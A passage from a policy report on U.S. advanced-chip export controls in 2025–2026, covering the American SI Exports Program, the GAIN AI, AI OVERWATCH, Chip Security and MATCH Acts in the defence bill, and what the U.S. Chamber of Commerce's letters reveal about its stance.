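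| Public finance | Clear sources and a stronger development finance agency | Priority referrals, with no promise of money |

In exceptional cases, a foreign company can also supply the main hardware or the AI models, but only in a package for its home country. The exception would not help the Japanese company in Vietnam, which would have to join as an ordinary member.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages in November. By then the program was called the American SI Exports Program. An executive order had replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing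 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack, which is closer to the flexibility the Chamber had asked for.

Some doubt that the programme will achieve much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use it as a foreign policy tool and not for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Companies would still benefit from quicker licence reviews on such deals, but the United States would gain few customers it would otherwise have lost to China.

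### Thresholds, quantities and China

ITA had asked for views on national security regulations, so the Chamber could have discussed chip controls in detail. The Chamber did not say how powerful a chip should be before an exporter needs a licence, how many chips a trusted partner should be able to buy, or whether certification would replace licences. The programme's rules provide only for faster reviews, and companies still need any licences the law requires.

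With the Diffusion Rule's caps gone, the U.S. government now settles the size of chip exports with individual governments. In November 2026 it agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Even at $100,000 a chip, $20 billion would buy 200,000 chips, four times the 50,000 H100s in the rule's default cap for a middle-group country such as Qatar. The Chamber gave no view on how large such exports should be.

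The Chamber also did not name China in the letter. That same month, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. Opponents of those sales could cite the Chamber's call for "preventing access by foreign adversaries", and supporters could cite its warning about "excessive restrictions".

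## Chip-export bills and the Chamber's letters on the defence bill

While BIS was working out how to replace the Diffusion Rule, members of Congress tried to write chip controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might fail on their own. The House and Senate each write a version, and negotiators combine the two. The Chamber wrote to Congress about the bill in 2025 and 2026.

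### The GAIN AI Act of 2025

In 2025 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have required chip makers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. If a Chinese company ordered 10,000 chips and American start-ups wanted 4,000 of them, at most 6,000 could have gone to China.

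Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the bill. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a critique by the think tank CSIS, quotes the bill's stated purpose as ensuring that American customers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants". Supporters argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers and companies could not use, according to a summary on Mondaq. Opponents replied that the risk of a shortage at home was exaggerated. Like critics of the Diffusion Rule, they also feared that foreign partners would turn to rival suppliers.

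The Act's effect would have depended on how scarce chips were, which was in dispute. If American buyers could already get all the chips they wanted, few would have used their right of first refusal, and chip makers would have lost little beyond the time spent on paperwork. In a severe shortage, the Act would have been almost an export ban.

The paperwork alone was a serious objection. On 5 September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told congressional leaders that companies could not comply with the requirements in practice, and called the Act an "unprecedented expansion in scope and intent of export controls". This description was reasonable, because officials normally consider whether a foreign buyer is dangerous, not whether an American would like the same product. CSIS added that the Act would have covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions,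 which CSIS thought posed no threat to national security.

Three days later the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2025), warned that burdensome chip restrictions could hinder the spread of American AI around the world. Nvidia, an ITI member, also lobbied against the Act with White House support, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), a technology news report. The House version had no matching provision, and the negotiators left the Act out of the final bill.

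### The Chamber's letters in 2025

On 29 September, three weeks after the two associations wrote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent its own requests to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The requests covered weapons procurement, space, firefighting foam, cybersecurity and housing, but did not mention the GAIN AI Act.

The letter did mention export controls in connection with Russia. American companies that stopped doing business there to comply with U.S. sanctions and export controls were losing lawsuits in Russian courts, and the Chamber said American law did not stop the winners from enforcing those judgments in the United States. For example, a Russian customer could win a lawsuit there against an American manufacturer for cancelling a banned delivery, then try to collect from the manufacturer's U.S. assets. The Chamber wanted Congress to adopt Senate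 Amendment 3903, which would have closed this loophole.

On 10 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended the Senate for passing its version of the defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. On 10 December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Key Vote Letter on the NDAA* (2025) supported the compromise bill, which did not include the Act. The Chamber uses key vote letters to warn members of Congress that it may count the vote when it rates them. It applauded final passage on 17 December. Because the Chamber praised the bill both with and without the Act, these statements are not evidence of what it thought of the Act.

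The omission of the GAIN AI Act from the September letter is only slightly more informative. The Chamber introduced its list as a selection from "the many provisions we support", so it may have supported others that it left out. But it also listed provisions it wanted changed, and it would probably have included the Act there if it had been a main concern. The Chamber has been willing to oppose national security measures publicly. In June 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) published a coalition letter that "firmly" opposed the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, a proposal to screen American investment abroad.

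The silence therefore makes strong opposition less likely, but the Chamber could still have mildly opposed the Act, mildly supported it or had no position. Its members may have disagreed about the Act, since it would have helped companies that buy chips at the expense of those that sell them. The Chamber may also have left the issue to the technology associations, or raised it privately.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

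Chip controls returned in 2026 as three bills. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, published a coalition letter asking Congress to put chip controls in the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The letter warned that China was eroding the American lead through smuggling, rented computing power, chips made in China with equipment from allied countries, and "distillation attacks", which use a model's answers to train a competing model. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reprinted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that by mid-July Senate leaders planned to include all three bills in the manager's amendment, a package of additions to the NDAA.

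Banks also sponsored the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, with Elizabeth Warren among the co-sponsors. It would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, down from two years originally. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving an export licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block it. The version under negotiation in December also addressed Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

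American Compass, a conservative think tank, says the Act would turn the existing restrictions on the most powerful chips into law. Supporters want this because an administration can relax its own rules, as the Trump administration did with the H200. The Act would prevent the president from relaxing the rules for Blackwell-class chips and let Congress challenge a decision to relax them for other chips.

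ITI argued that the three bills would weaken American companies in global markets, and called 18 months "an eternity". At the pace BIS had assumed in the Diffusion Rule, about one generation a year, Blackwell could be more than a generation old when the ban ended. The Act's supporters want that delay. The immediate cost to Nvidia would probably be small, because it already can't sell Blackwell chips to China. Even H200 sales there brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

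### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling. Under rules that the Commerce Department would write, advanced AI chips sold to other countries would need either a way to track their location or regular checks on inventory. Exporters would also have to report chips that buyers had diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42–0 in March 2026. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate bill.

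American Compass supports the Act because location checks would make smuggling easier to detect. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China. Location checks would also have helped enforce the Diffusion Rule, which relied on buyers to account for their own chips.

Industry groups led by ITI objected in a letter of 3 September that "merely creating the impression" of greater government control over American technology was harmful, because foreign customers would come to distrust the technology. A foreign government that buys chips for its hospitals or tax office might well dislike Washington knowing where they are.

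But Nvidia has since moved in the same direction. On 30 November it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can track processors for U.S. government audits. It made the announcement under heavy political pressure, so it may still share ITI's worry about foreign customers, but it evidently thought it could impose tracking on some of them without losing too much business.

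### The MATCH Act

The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), concerns the machines that make chips. Its name stands for "Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware". It would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls on sales to China into line with American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to their companies' machines, using a rule that covers foreign products made with American software, technology or parts. The bill would most affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

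The sponsors argue in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American and allied companies should face the same restrictions. If only American toolmakers have to stop selling a machine, they lose the sale and a Chinese chip factory can still buy a similar one from an allied company.

The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the cost to the company could be substantial. The negotiators have softened the bill. ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original bill would have banned such work at the facilities it covered.

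In its 2022 letter on AI exports, the Chamber asked Washington to coordinate new controls with like-minded countries. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would seek that coordination by threatening to act alone if allies refused, so someone who agreed with the letter could reasonably support or oppose the bill.

### Business groups divide

The three bills split both the technology industry and conservatives. Anthropic supported all three and left ITI over its campaign against them, according to Curi's *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). ITI's other members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Three right-leaning groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep the bills in the NDAA despite White House opposition, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026).

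ITI said its September letter showed "widespread support" for its position in "the technology and broader business sectors". Whether the Chamber signed the letter is unconfirmed, though it sometimes works with ITI on semiconductors. The US-Taiwan Business Council (2026) published a May 2026 letter about the tax credit for chip factories, signed by both groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and 15 other organisations. That letter was about making chips in the United States, a cause on which chip makers and their customers can easily agree.

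### The Chamber's letters in 2026

On 4 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee to support a plan for mediating disputes over the military's right to repair its equipment and to oppose limits on stock buybacks by defence contractors. The buyback limits were not yet in the bill, but the Chamber expected someone to propose them, so it is willing to object to a measure before it reaches the text. The letter does not mention the chip bills, but it predates the July reports that the Senate would include them, so the omission is very weak evidence of the Chamber's position on them.

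The Chamber wrote again in October, when the two Armed Services Committees were working on a combined bill. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it highlighted six provisions that it supported:

- longer procurement contracts and a bigger role for businesses of all sizes;
- mediation of intellectual property disputes;
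- an extension of the law on sharing information about cyber threats;
- a trial of commercial data centres in orbit;
- an extension for the Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports;
- cooperation against organised retail crime.

None of these is a chip-export control. But the retail-crime measure was in the same Senate manager's amendment as the three chip bills, so the Chamber was following at least part of that package.

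The Chamber also asked for changes, including the removal of a Senate provision restricting buybacks and dividends. It objected to a proposal that would give the Pentagon broader rights to contractors' technical data by default. It is unconfirmed whether the Chamber also asked for changes to the chip bills. It did not include them in its list of supported provisions, but that does not establish whether it opposed them.

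No separate Chamber letter on any of the three bills has turned up. Lobbying disclosures might show whether the Chamber worked on them. Federal law requires lobbying organisations to report each quarter which issues and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took.

### The bills in December 2026

The bills remained stalled with the rest of the NDAA through the autumn. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on it in July because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. In November, reports emerged of a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman whom U.S. authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing has denied that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the U.S. government suspects of helping China get restricted chips.

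House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were also promoting a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the NDAA. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed. At the hearing later that day, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, and asked why Huang now said he supported it. Huang said he didn't recall the comment.

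As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the combined bill. Both chambers still had to pass it, and President Trump could then stop the chip controls only by vetoing the whole defence bill.
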